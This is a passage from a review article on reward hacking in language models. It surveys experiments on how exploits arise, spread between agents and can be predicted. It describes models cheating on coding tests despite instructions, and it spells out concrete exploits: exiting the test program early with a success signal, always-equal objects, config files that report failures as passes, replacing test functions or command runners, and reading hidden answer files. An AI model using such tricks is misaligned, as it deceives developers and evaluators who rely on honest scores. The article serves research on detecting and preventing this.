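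Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, which they think led the models straight to the nearest reward. The evidence is weak, since the untrained models did badly and the study has no comparison agent that started without prior knowledge. The rewards may explain the loop in Boat Race more simply. Going back and forth earned about 22 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps, so training would have done little to favor laps even if a model had tried one.

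Models also got stuck in habits that were not exploits. In a puzzle about reaching a goal on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for each further step. Only the largest model learned to reach the goal almost every time, and only in one of its training runs.

### One agent's discovery as another's starting knowledge

Agents that share a record of their work can learn an exploit without finding it themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Each problem had one wrong answer in its tests. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

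Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, so they could not have learned to cheat from their teammates. Vaid attributed the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

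In later rounds, the record showed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted exploit, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from the problems, because some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record. Adding one accepted exploit to the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted exploit.

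An agent that reads about an exploit can use it before getting any feedback on its own work, so the exploit counts towards its first-attempt rate even if another agent found it minutes earlier. Tests of single agents can therefore greatly underestimate how much a team will cheat. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating and the agents act independently, a team of 16 has about a 69% chance that at least one cheats in the first round. If the record then shows that the exploit was accepted, most of the team may use it in the next round.

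A record can give an agent both a method and permission to use it. Permission clearly mattered, because the share of agents that copied the exploit fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance. But 68% is far above the rate for agents working alone, so seeing code that passed the tests probably also had an effect. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents could also learn from their teammates' failures. When the record showed six honest programs failing the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

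On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The gap shrank when a fresh agent received only the previous agent's notes: 39% cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted exploit, and 32% if it had seen an empty record. The models' weights did not change during these experiments, so an exploit could carry over only through text that an agent read.

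A single exploit could also spread through a larger group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. No work was marked as accepted. Among the other agents, the rate of cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted exploit to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate reached only 12%.

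An exploit learned in training can spread in the same way. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce and strengthen exploits in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Agents built on these models then led stronger commercial models to use exploits too. The commercial models thus started a task with information that another model had gained through trial and error during training.

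A teammate's example doesn't always have much effect. Ozer and colleagues added a scripted teammate that announced it had written the expected answer into its code, and the overall cheating rate rose only from 62.9% to 66.2%. Each agent had a different problem, so none could copy the teammate's code. The message came after every agent had run its tests once. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents submitted as soon as their tests passed, so none of them read it. Most Claude agents read the message, but none cheated.

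DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate had more room to rise or fall. The model cheated in 78.3% of episodes when the teammate was silent, 98.3% when the teammate admitted cheating, and 45.0% when the teammate honestly reported the faulty test. Examples seem to matter most for models that, without one, cheat in some episodes but not others.

### When each route dominates

Language models are most likely to exploit a task at the first attempt when they can see how the scoring works or where the answers are. Roth and colleagues tested this by hiding the Wordle answer file at six levels of difficulty. The instructions gave the file's location at the easiest level, while at the hardest the file was encrypted and the agent had to find the key in a crowded set of folders. The exploit rate fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when they knew where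 it was, and never when they had to look for it. So when these two models didn't cheat in the ten-game series, it was probably because they didn't search, rather than because they were unwilling to cheat.

Prior knowledge is also more useful when the software is familiar. In an unfamiliar simulator with nothing to read, an agent has to learn from the results of its actions, as the small models did when they learned the Boat Race loop in training. Access to source code can make up for unfamiliarity, which is probably why models used the planted bugs so often. Even a knowledgeable model has to probe the environment to find out what works when it can see neither the code nor the scoring.

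The difficulty of the honest task mainly affects when a model uses what it knows. If the instructions or tests show that honest work will fail, the model can cheat immediately, as GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. If the model learns this only from a failed attempt, it cheats later, even if it knew how all along. A tester could check whether a model discovered the exploit late or only used it late by showing it the failed test result at the start. If Gemini 3.6 Flash then cheated in its first submission, a lack of knowledge could not explain why it usually waited.

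## Training experiments that change what the model knows

Researchers who control a model's training can change one part of it and see the effect, which they can't do by testing a finished model. Some have added documents or worked examples about exploits, and others have changed how much reward honest work can earn. These experiments come closest to a causal test, although few of them change only one thing.

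### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model cheats more after reading that models like it cheat, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of realistic but fictional documents. In the first set, of 149.9 million tokens, Claude always exploits its scorer when it gets the chance. In the second, of 92.3 million tokens, Claude never does, and Anthropic's training environments are secure. Neither set contained a demonstration of an exploit. The researchers then continued the pre-training of several models on one set or the other, going through it three times.

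The researchers then measured exploit rates on tasks written by a language model. One task was to write a persuasive phone review from the phone's specifications, and the exploit was to exaggerate. They also gave a version of Claude Haiku simple Python problems along with the scoring code, which had a flaw that let a program overwrite the test function.

| Exploit rate | No documents | "Claude cheats" | "Claude never cheats" |
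|---|---|---|---|
| Written tasks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Written tasks, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Attempts to overwrite the tests, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

*Results from Hu, Wright and colleagues. The last row follows a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers.*

The effect did not appear in every model. One did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, and another did not cheat less after reading that Claude never cheats. The criteria for the written tasks were also loose. One was whether a text used overly complex language, so an honest answer could count as an exploit.

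Exploit rates had changed by the first check, after 16 training steps, and most of the change came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. By then the models had not finished one pass through either set, so the extra length of the first set is unlikely to explain the results.

Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so reading about the subject can't by itself explain why one set raised the rate and the other lowered it. The sets differed in their claims about Claude and its training. The experiment therefore changed the models' propensity more than their ability. The written tasks took no special skill to exploit, and in the Python test, every model could read about the flaw in the scoring code's comments.

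Only the Haiku model trained on claims that Claude cheats succeeded in overwriting the tests, in 0.03% of cases. A tester would probably miss a rate that low, but a training run with 256 samples per step would produce a successful exploit about every 13 steps.

The researchers next gave the Haiku models more realistic later training, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Both methods reduced test overwriting to zero or nearly zero and removed nearly all of the added deception. The exploit rate on the written tasks remained slightly higher, though some of the increases were small enough to be chance. The reduction from training on text that describes Claude as never cheating remained after the reinforcement learning but not after the training on example answers.

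The documents could still influence the models after later training had hidden their effect. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models on helpful answers, after which the models rarely reasoned about maximising reward. The researchers then put them in an environment that rewarded exploits as well as honest solutions. All the models began to cheat more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude cheats reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

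OpenAI uses the same kind of document training to change what a model believes its scorer prefers, and measures how far the model's behaviour follows that belief. In a simpler example, researchers asked a model for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of text in the prompt described a scorer that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Choosing an even number takes no skill, so the answer reflects only the model's propensity to satisfy the scorer over the request.

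### Teaching exploits before reinforcement learning

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model changes after it learns to exploit coding environments that Anthropic uses for real training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find the exploits unaided. This means the starting model rarely used the exploits, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore described the exploits in the prompt or in documents used to train the model before reinforcement learning.

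There were three exploits, all aimed at the program that runs the tests:

- The submitted code ends the test program early, with a signal that means success.
- The code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, much like the tensor o3 built in METR's tests.
- The model adds a configuration file that makes the test program report failures as passes.

Claude learned to use these exploits during reinforcement learning, and then also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

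Outsiders could not check this result directly because they had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the three exploits.

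Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers tested separately whether the models knew about the exploits and whether they tended to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models that had studied the documents mentioned the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that had not. But on coding problems where the prompt did not describe the exploits, the models that had studied the documents used them extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

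Reinforcement learning then made the exploits common in both Olmo models, in each of two runs, but did not do so in either GPT-OSS model. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned them in most runs, even though the same prompt told them not to use them. The prompt may have worked more reliably because it gives the model the description at every attempt, whereas a model that has only read the documents has to recall the exploit while solving a programming problem.

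The difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS is hard to interpret because the Olmo models were trained on the documents before they had learned to follow instructions, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through all of OpenAI's training. Golechha and colleagues also had to encourage exploration in the runs that relied on documents, partly by sampling more attempts for each problem. Exploits emerged more consistently when they kept mainly problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could seldom solve.

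Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues ran a second replication to produce agents for their study of how exploits spread between agents. They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 49,000 documents that described the three exploits as misaligned behaviour. All four models still learned to cheat during 500 steps of reinforcement learning, but they differed in which exploit they used most. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 mostly ended the test program early, while the larger Qwen model mostly altered the test reports. All four were trained on the same documents and received the same kind of reward, so the difference must have come from something else, such as their original pre-training or chance successes early in the run.

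Two of these models provide a rough test of whether the documents were necessary. The researchers trained versions with reinforcement learning but no documents, and others with documents but no reinforcement learning. Both kinds rarely passed the tests, honestly or by cheating. This suggests that neither the documents nor reinforcement learning was enough alone. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers were measuring how much these agents led other agents to cheat, not how often they used exploits themselves.

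They also compared five prompts that described the exploits, ranging from a request to use them to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would. The prohibitions delayed exploits and reduced them modestly, but almost every solution that passed was still an exploit. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded prohibition halfway through a training run, the exploit rate dropped for a while and then recovered. An instruction can make a model less likely to try an exploit, but if the model still tries it occasionally, rewarding those attempts can gradually undo the effect.

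### Worked examples of cheating

Unlike documents that describe an exploit, worked examples show a model carrying it out. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how many such examples it takes to change what a model learns later. The model's task is to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can rewrite either. A separate program checks the arithmetic against the original numbers, so the researchers knew exactly which passing solutions were exploits.

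Eight models went through reinforcement learning without any examples, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave models about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated.

After training on these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of the larger models had begun to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and almost never cheated.

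This comparison changed more than the models' exposure to exploits, because their training also included some 15,400 honest solutions. In a cleaner second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on exactly 2,000 examples each and varied only the share that showed cheating (5%, 10% or 20%). Exploits appeared latest with the 5% share in all three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the exploit rate eventually reached about 80% with every share, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the higher shares.

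The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's solutions, cheated almost entirely by editing the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, but o4-mini's exploits included tampering with the test, so the larger model was probably copying its examples.

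### One loophole or twenty-six

The research group EleutherAI expected reinforcement learning to produce exploits fairly easily, but found that it did not. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed scorer, and a secure scorer checks whether the program works. The easiest exploits only require adding a certain comment to the code. In one of the hardest, the submitted program alters the inputs that the scorer uses to calculate the correct answer. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

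Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned these exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI tried many variations, including feedback on first attempts and different mixes of exploits. In one run, the measure of exploits rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with errors that the weak tests missed.

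In the LeetCode experiment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-4B, learned much faster. The scorer called a function named `run_tests()`, which a program could replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the name but did not say that the function could be replaced. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 samples per step, that rate would produce about one attempt every four steps, or around 20 in the 80 to 100 steps the model took to discover the loophole.

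When training ended at 200 steps, the model was exploiting the loophole in about 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. Copies trained on the same problems with the loophole closed cheated about 0% of the time, so the exploits came from the reward available through the loophole and not from coding practice in general.

The smaller model learned faster, so a lack of size or general ability can't explain EleutherAI's difficulty. The difference is more likely to be that the same trick worked on every LeetCode problem. Each success made the model more likely to use the exploit on all the others, and it did not have to notice anything about the particular task. In EleutherAI's environment, a trick that fooled one scorer often failed on another. If all 26 types were equally common, only about 10 samples in a step of 256 would involve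 each type. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits without success, so this may not be the whole explanation.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't carry a propensity to cheat from one problem to another. To test this, the group trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

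This experiment separates ability from propensity unusually well. The two models found exploits at about the same rate when asked to look, so greater ability can't explain why GPT-OSS cheated so much more than Qwen when not asked. Without the request, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it was able to find and Qwen used less than 15%, assuming that both models used every exploit they found when asked. The true figures may be higher, because the request probably also made the models search harder.

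The training examples mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted. There were a few exceptions, including a type of exploit that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could find only after training. EleutherAI switched its reinforcement-learning work to GPT-OSS 20B and has since developed a method for spotting exploits while they are still rare in training.

### Making honest work less rewarding

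Researchers can also change the reward while keeping the model's knowledge the same. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B on LeetCode problems. As in the other LeetCode experiment, the models could replace the test function. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

Both models began rewriting the tests in the first training step, but rarely gained anything from it because they wrote real tests, which their own solutions then failed. After about 10 steps, they mostly stopped and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that printed a message and could not fail. The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model.

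Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model trained on their work might do the same. The models also wrote tests that their own programs failed, which suggests the tests weren't meant for cheating. On this reading, the reward later turned a harmless habit into an exploit. Either way, the habit made the exploit easier for them to find than for Qwen3-4B, which almost never touched the test function before training.

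The researchers then lowered the cap on how many correct solutions could influence each training step from 50 to 10, while keeping the exploit and the models' starting knowledge the same. As the cap fell, the honest phase became shorter and the exploits returned sooner in both models. This is some of the clearest evidence that the reward affects when a model adopts an exploit. It also fits the way GRPO favours exploits on hard tasks.

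Easier problems gave the models more chances to earn reward without cheating. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems and never returned to cheating, but Llama 3.2 3B did return to it, probably because it still failed more often. The remedy therefore depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the problems.

### Discovery without supplied knowledge

Models can find exploits without documents or hints. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without telling them about any exploits. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, though the researchers had arranged the environments into a curriculum to encourage exploration. The exploits they learned included overwriting tests, copying expected answers and skipping checks.

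In one environment, different problems ran their tests in different ways so that no single exploit would work on all of them. GPT-OSS still found one that did. All the tests were commands that reported success or failure when they finished, so the model replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. Nobody had planted this exploit, but anyone who knew how such commands work could have devised it.

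GPT-OSS 120B was one of the models that failed to learn exploits from documents in the replication by Golechha and colleagues. It almost certainly had the necessary knowledge, since here it discovered several of the same tricks by itself. The environments and training methods differed, and the environments here offered a wider choice of exploits. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find a particular exploit.

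The trained models also cheated more in environments they had not seen before. One environment was designed to tempt them to speed up a calculation by using more processors than they were allowed. GPT-OSS instead mostly did long calculations before timing started and reused the results during the timed run. In a maze environment, the models could read the file containing the scoring code, but they often didn't look for it. When they found it, they exploited it successfully.

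Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of exploits and a tendency to use them, but not much persistence. The models often tried the first exploit they generated and then stopped. This resembles finding exploits from prior knowledge, except that the models had gained some of that knowledge through trial and error in earlier environments.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found a similar carry-over when they trained models on a series of environments with increasingly sophisticated exploits. According to Hu, Wright and colleagues, this training made the models exploit the remaining environments more and could lead them to alter their own reward function directly.

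Ordinary reasoning training may have a milder version of this effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, including DeepSeek V3 with R1 and Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, and found that exploit rates rose after reasoning training in every pair. The rise was smallest in the Olmo pair, whose starting model had already been trained on reasoning written by R1 and QwQ-32B. It may have picked up some of their habits from those examples, much as the models in *Countdown-Code* picked up exploits from o4-mini.

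These models are much closer to commercial ones than a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a planted loophole, but the comparison is less controlled. The developers chose the training data, and the researchers could not see whether exploits had earned reward. They say they can't tell how much of the increase came from reinforced exploits and how much from the general reasoning style that the training teaches.

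The paper also tested six commercial models at low and high reasoning effort, without changing their weights. All six cheated more at high effort, but in three cases the difference was small enough to be chance. Two Claude models were also tested with no reasoning, and their exploit rates were highest, or tied for highest, in that setting. Longer reasoning during the test therefore doesn't seem to increase cheating consistently, which makes it a slightly less convincing explanation for the large increase after training.

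### How far the results carry over

Most of the controlled experiments used models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and supplying knowledge may matter less in larger ones. The strongest commercial models already know how to end a test program early or override an equality check, as o3 showed without being trained on special documents about exploits. Training them on another 70,000 documents about such tricks would probably teach them little. Documents that describe how AI models behave could still change their propensity to use these tricks, and in the experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues the effect on reward-seeking reasoning was greater in larger models.

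Planted exploits also make the number of training steps hard to generalise. Researchers usually choose simple exploits that work every time, so that they appear within an affordable run. A flaw in a real training environment may affect only a few tasks, and a model may then learn to exploit it as slowly as the Qwen 3 models learned EleutherAI's exploits. But a real run may also last far longer, use a stronger model and contain flaws that nobody has noticed. The 25 steps in one LeetCode experiment and the 80 to 100 in the other are therefore weak evidence of how soon an exploit would appear in a commercial training run.

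## Attempts to predict exploits before they appear

Researchers can try to predict which exploit an agent will use, which models and tasks it will appear in, or when in training it will become common. A method that works for one of these predictions may be useless for the others. Most forecasts of timing start from an exploit that the researchers planted. Auditors look for unknown exploits but rarely measure how often an ordinary agent would use them.

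### How common the behaviour is before training

The more frequent a rewarded behaviour is before training, the sooner it should take over. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments on this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a service for training models, asked it to write short texts and scored each one as

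reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The visible score measured how well the text met the stated criteria, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained a secret word and 0 otherwise, and w set its weight. With w = 0.2, a text that met 70% of the criteria would get 0.56 without the word and 0.76 with it. The prompt never mentioned the word or the hidden score. The word stands in for a flaw in a scorer, and checking for the word is enough to tell whether the model exploited it.

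In one set of runs, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other criteria, and trained a separate copy of the model for each secret word.

| Secret word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
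| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

*Results from Prime Intellect.*

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner. Above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling of that frequency saved three to five steps. Below 1%, the pattern is less consistent. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost the same time, and "Tuesday" took more than twice as long. The three lowest percentages correspond to one, two and three stories out of 640, so chance could have put these words in the wrong order.

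Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only slows an exploit down and that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe. But even the untrained model would have used "Tuesday" about 20 times in the 12,800 stories of a 100-step run, at 128 stories per step. A word that appears in one in a million stories would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

The same word could also take over at very different times. The secret word "silver" took over after 38 steps when the model earned a visible score only for meeting every criterion, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when there was a single criterion, which the model met from the start, and 77 when the model got partial credit for seven criteria that it could gradually learn to meet. According to Prime Intellect, the hidden score has the most influence when the visible score can't improve, because the task is either too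 hard or already solved. Banning the letter "v", which rules out "silver", encouraged the model to use the word, apparently because the ban made the visible score harder to raise. Prime Intellect gives one figure for each condition, so luck may account for some of the differences.

### Simulating the training run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give stronger evidence that the starting frequency of exploits is not enough to predict when they will become common. They collected 325 training runs in which small Qwen3 models worked on LeetCode problems with a known loophole, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes reached onset much later than one that rarely did. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of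 the problems, and it varied between runs with the same settings.

An exploit's starting frequency also did not always predict whether it would become dominant. In one environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, many of the programs that did so were wrong solutions that happened to pass, and far fewer had the expected answers hardcoded. The hardcoded programs nevertheless came to dominate training.

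Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator of the whole run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, exploits it or does neither. At each step, it draws random attempts from these probabilities and adjusts them roughly as GRPO would, so that a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. They estimate the size of these effects from a few real runs. Simulating a run takes very little compute because it doesn't involve the model's billions of parameters.

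Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset in eight set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each set-up to predict another five runs of the same set-up, the error was 23.5%. Chance evidently has a large effect on when an exploit takes over, so one run gives a developer only a rough idea of what will happen in the next.

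The simulator also helped the researchers choose the order of the problems. Four orders that looked good in simulation delayed the exploit's onset in real training by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones. But the simulator works only with problems from the same pool as the reference runs. It also needs a detector that recognises the exploit, so it can forecast when a known loophole will take over but can't produce an exploit that nobody has labelled.

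### Estimating rates too low to observe

An exploit may be so rare that no affordable test would show it. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which draws samples from a process that produces the rare event often, then reweights them by how likely the original process was to produce them. The model under study was a version of GPT-OSS 20B that EleutherAI was training on examples of exploits. The estimates concerned types of exploit that those examples did not include. The method has five steps:

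1. Take a copy of the starting model and train it on problems paired with exploits of the types in question, with no reasoning in between. EleutherAI calls this copy the donor.
2. Let the donor solve the problems with reasoning. Its reasoning now tends to lead towards exploits, but should still resemble the original model's, because no example told it how to reason.
3. Take the first few words of that reasoning and make the model under study continue from there.
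4. Check whether the finished program is an exploit.
5. Give each exploit a weight, equal to the probability that the model under study would have written the opening itself, divided by the probability that the donor would.

With m samples, the estimate is

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the opening in sample i, p is its probability under the model being studied, and q is its probability under the donor. Eᵢ is 1 if the sample ends in an exploit and 0 if not.

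Suppose the donor uses only two openings, A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the model under study writes A with probability 0.0008 and B with probability 0.0001. The weights are 0.0008/0.8 = 0.001 for A and 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 for B. Of ten samples from the donor, eight start with A, and four of those end in exploits. The other two start with B, and one of those ends in an exploit. The estimate is (4 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.0005)/10 = 0.00045, or about one exploit in 2,200 attempts. Without the donor, this estimate would take thousands of samples instead of ten.

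This method can underestimate the exploit rate because the donor may not use the openings that precede many of the exploits. Suppose the model under study starts half its attempts with an innocent remark about the problem, and 1% of those attempts end in an exploit. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the true rate, raising it from 0.045% to 0.545%. If the donor never starts that way, the estimate stays at 0.045%, about a twelfth of the true rate.

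This is roughly what happened. EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates it measured directly, by sampling the model up to 64 times on each problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

*Results from EleutherAI.*

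The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The last one shown is not a valid probability, which can happen when a few samples get very large weights. The estimates were close to the true values only once exploits were common enough to count directly, so they can't show that a training run is safe.

EleutherAI found the cause by reading the model's reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had apparently written exploitative programs by accident, while the donor's openings were about exploiting the scorer from the start. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7%. Language models can therefore find exploits by accident too, even in an experiment that trains them to cheat.

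The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually use each type of exploit in more than 10% of attempts. Every type that passed 10% had a higher slope than every type that didn't. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings instead, ranking the types by slope was no better than chance.

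That perfect score comes from an easy test. Exploits emerged in six of the 16 cases, and eight of the other ten cases came from control models that EleutherAI had trained on other material. The method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. EleutherAI also used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, which made the learning curve more predictable. The method is also limited to exploits that someone has already thought of, because the donor needs examples of them.

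### A warning sign in the model's own judgments

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for an earlier sign of exploits in what a model understands about its scorer. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems. The training tests were incomplete and could be exploited with the three familiar tricks of overriding equality, ending the test program early and adding a configuration file. The researchers used a complete set of tests, held out of training, to check which solutions worked.

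At regular checkpoints, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the training tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each solution did what the task required, whether the training tests would accept it, and what mechanism would explain that. The model saw no test results. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5, and people checked a sample of the grades. The precursor score is the share of these solutions on which the model earned at least 4 for all three answers. The paper calls the underlying ability PRIME, which is unrelated to the company Prime Intellect.

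The model began to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103. The combined score for these three kinds of understanding passed 0.35 at about step 124, which gave 40 steps of warning before the exploit rate reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the amount of warning could be different in a new run.

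The score also helped to predict how bad the problem would get. Among checkpoints with exploit rates below 5% at the time of the test, those with low precursor scores averaged 5% twenty steps later, and those with high scores averaged 37%. Checkpoints that were already exploiting the tests 15% to 30% of the time, but had low scores, averaged 25% after the same twenty steps. Judging by the exploit rate alone would therefore have raised concern about the wrong checkpoints. Reading the model's reasoning during training would have helped less than asking it questions, because about a third of the understanding of exploits that the questions revealed did not appear in that reasoning.

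However, a model can score highly and still rarely exploit its scorer. When the researchers switched a trained model to the complete tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its score stayed at about 0.73. The score may work as a warning mainly for models that learn during the run how exploits work. A model such as o3, which already knows that it can override an equality check, might score highly at the first step, so its score would be little help in predicting when it would start exploiting.

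### Searching for exploits before an environment is used

Developers can also have a model search for exploits before anyone trains or tests an agent in an environment. Roth and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Hao Wang and four colleagues showing that exploits alone could produce nearly perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* by automating the search with a system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, look for eight classes of flaw, then build and test an exploit.

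BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the exploit was a nine-line configuration file. The test program loads such files automatically, and this one changed every result to a pass. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

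BenchJack can read the scoring code, which an ordinary agent often can't. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models only the task descriptions for 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts. The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had similar exploits, such as reading an answer from an unprotected file or replacing a system program with a script that prints the expected output. One task, about setting up a virtual display, had three unrelated exploits.

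A model that can read the scoring code may find an exploit it would otherwise probably miss. In one task, the score was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. A model that had read the scoring code found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No model did this in 49 attempts without the scoring code, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.

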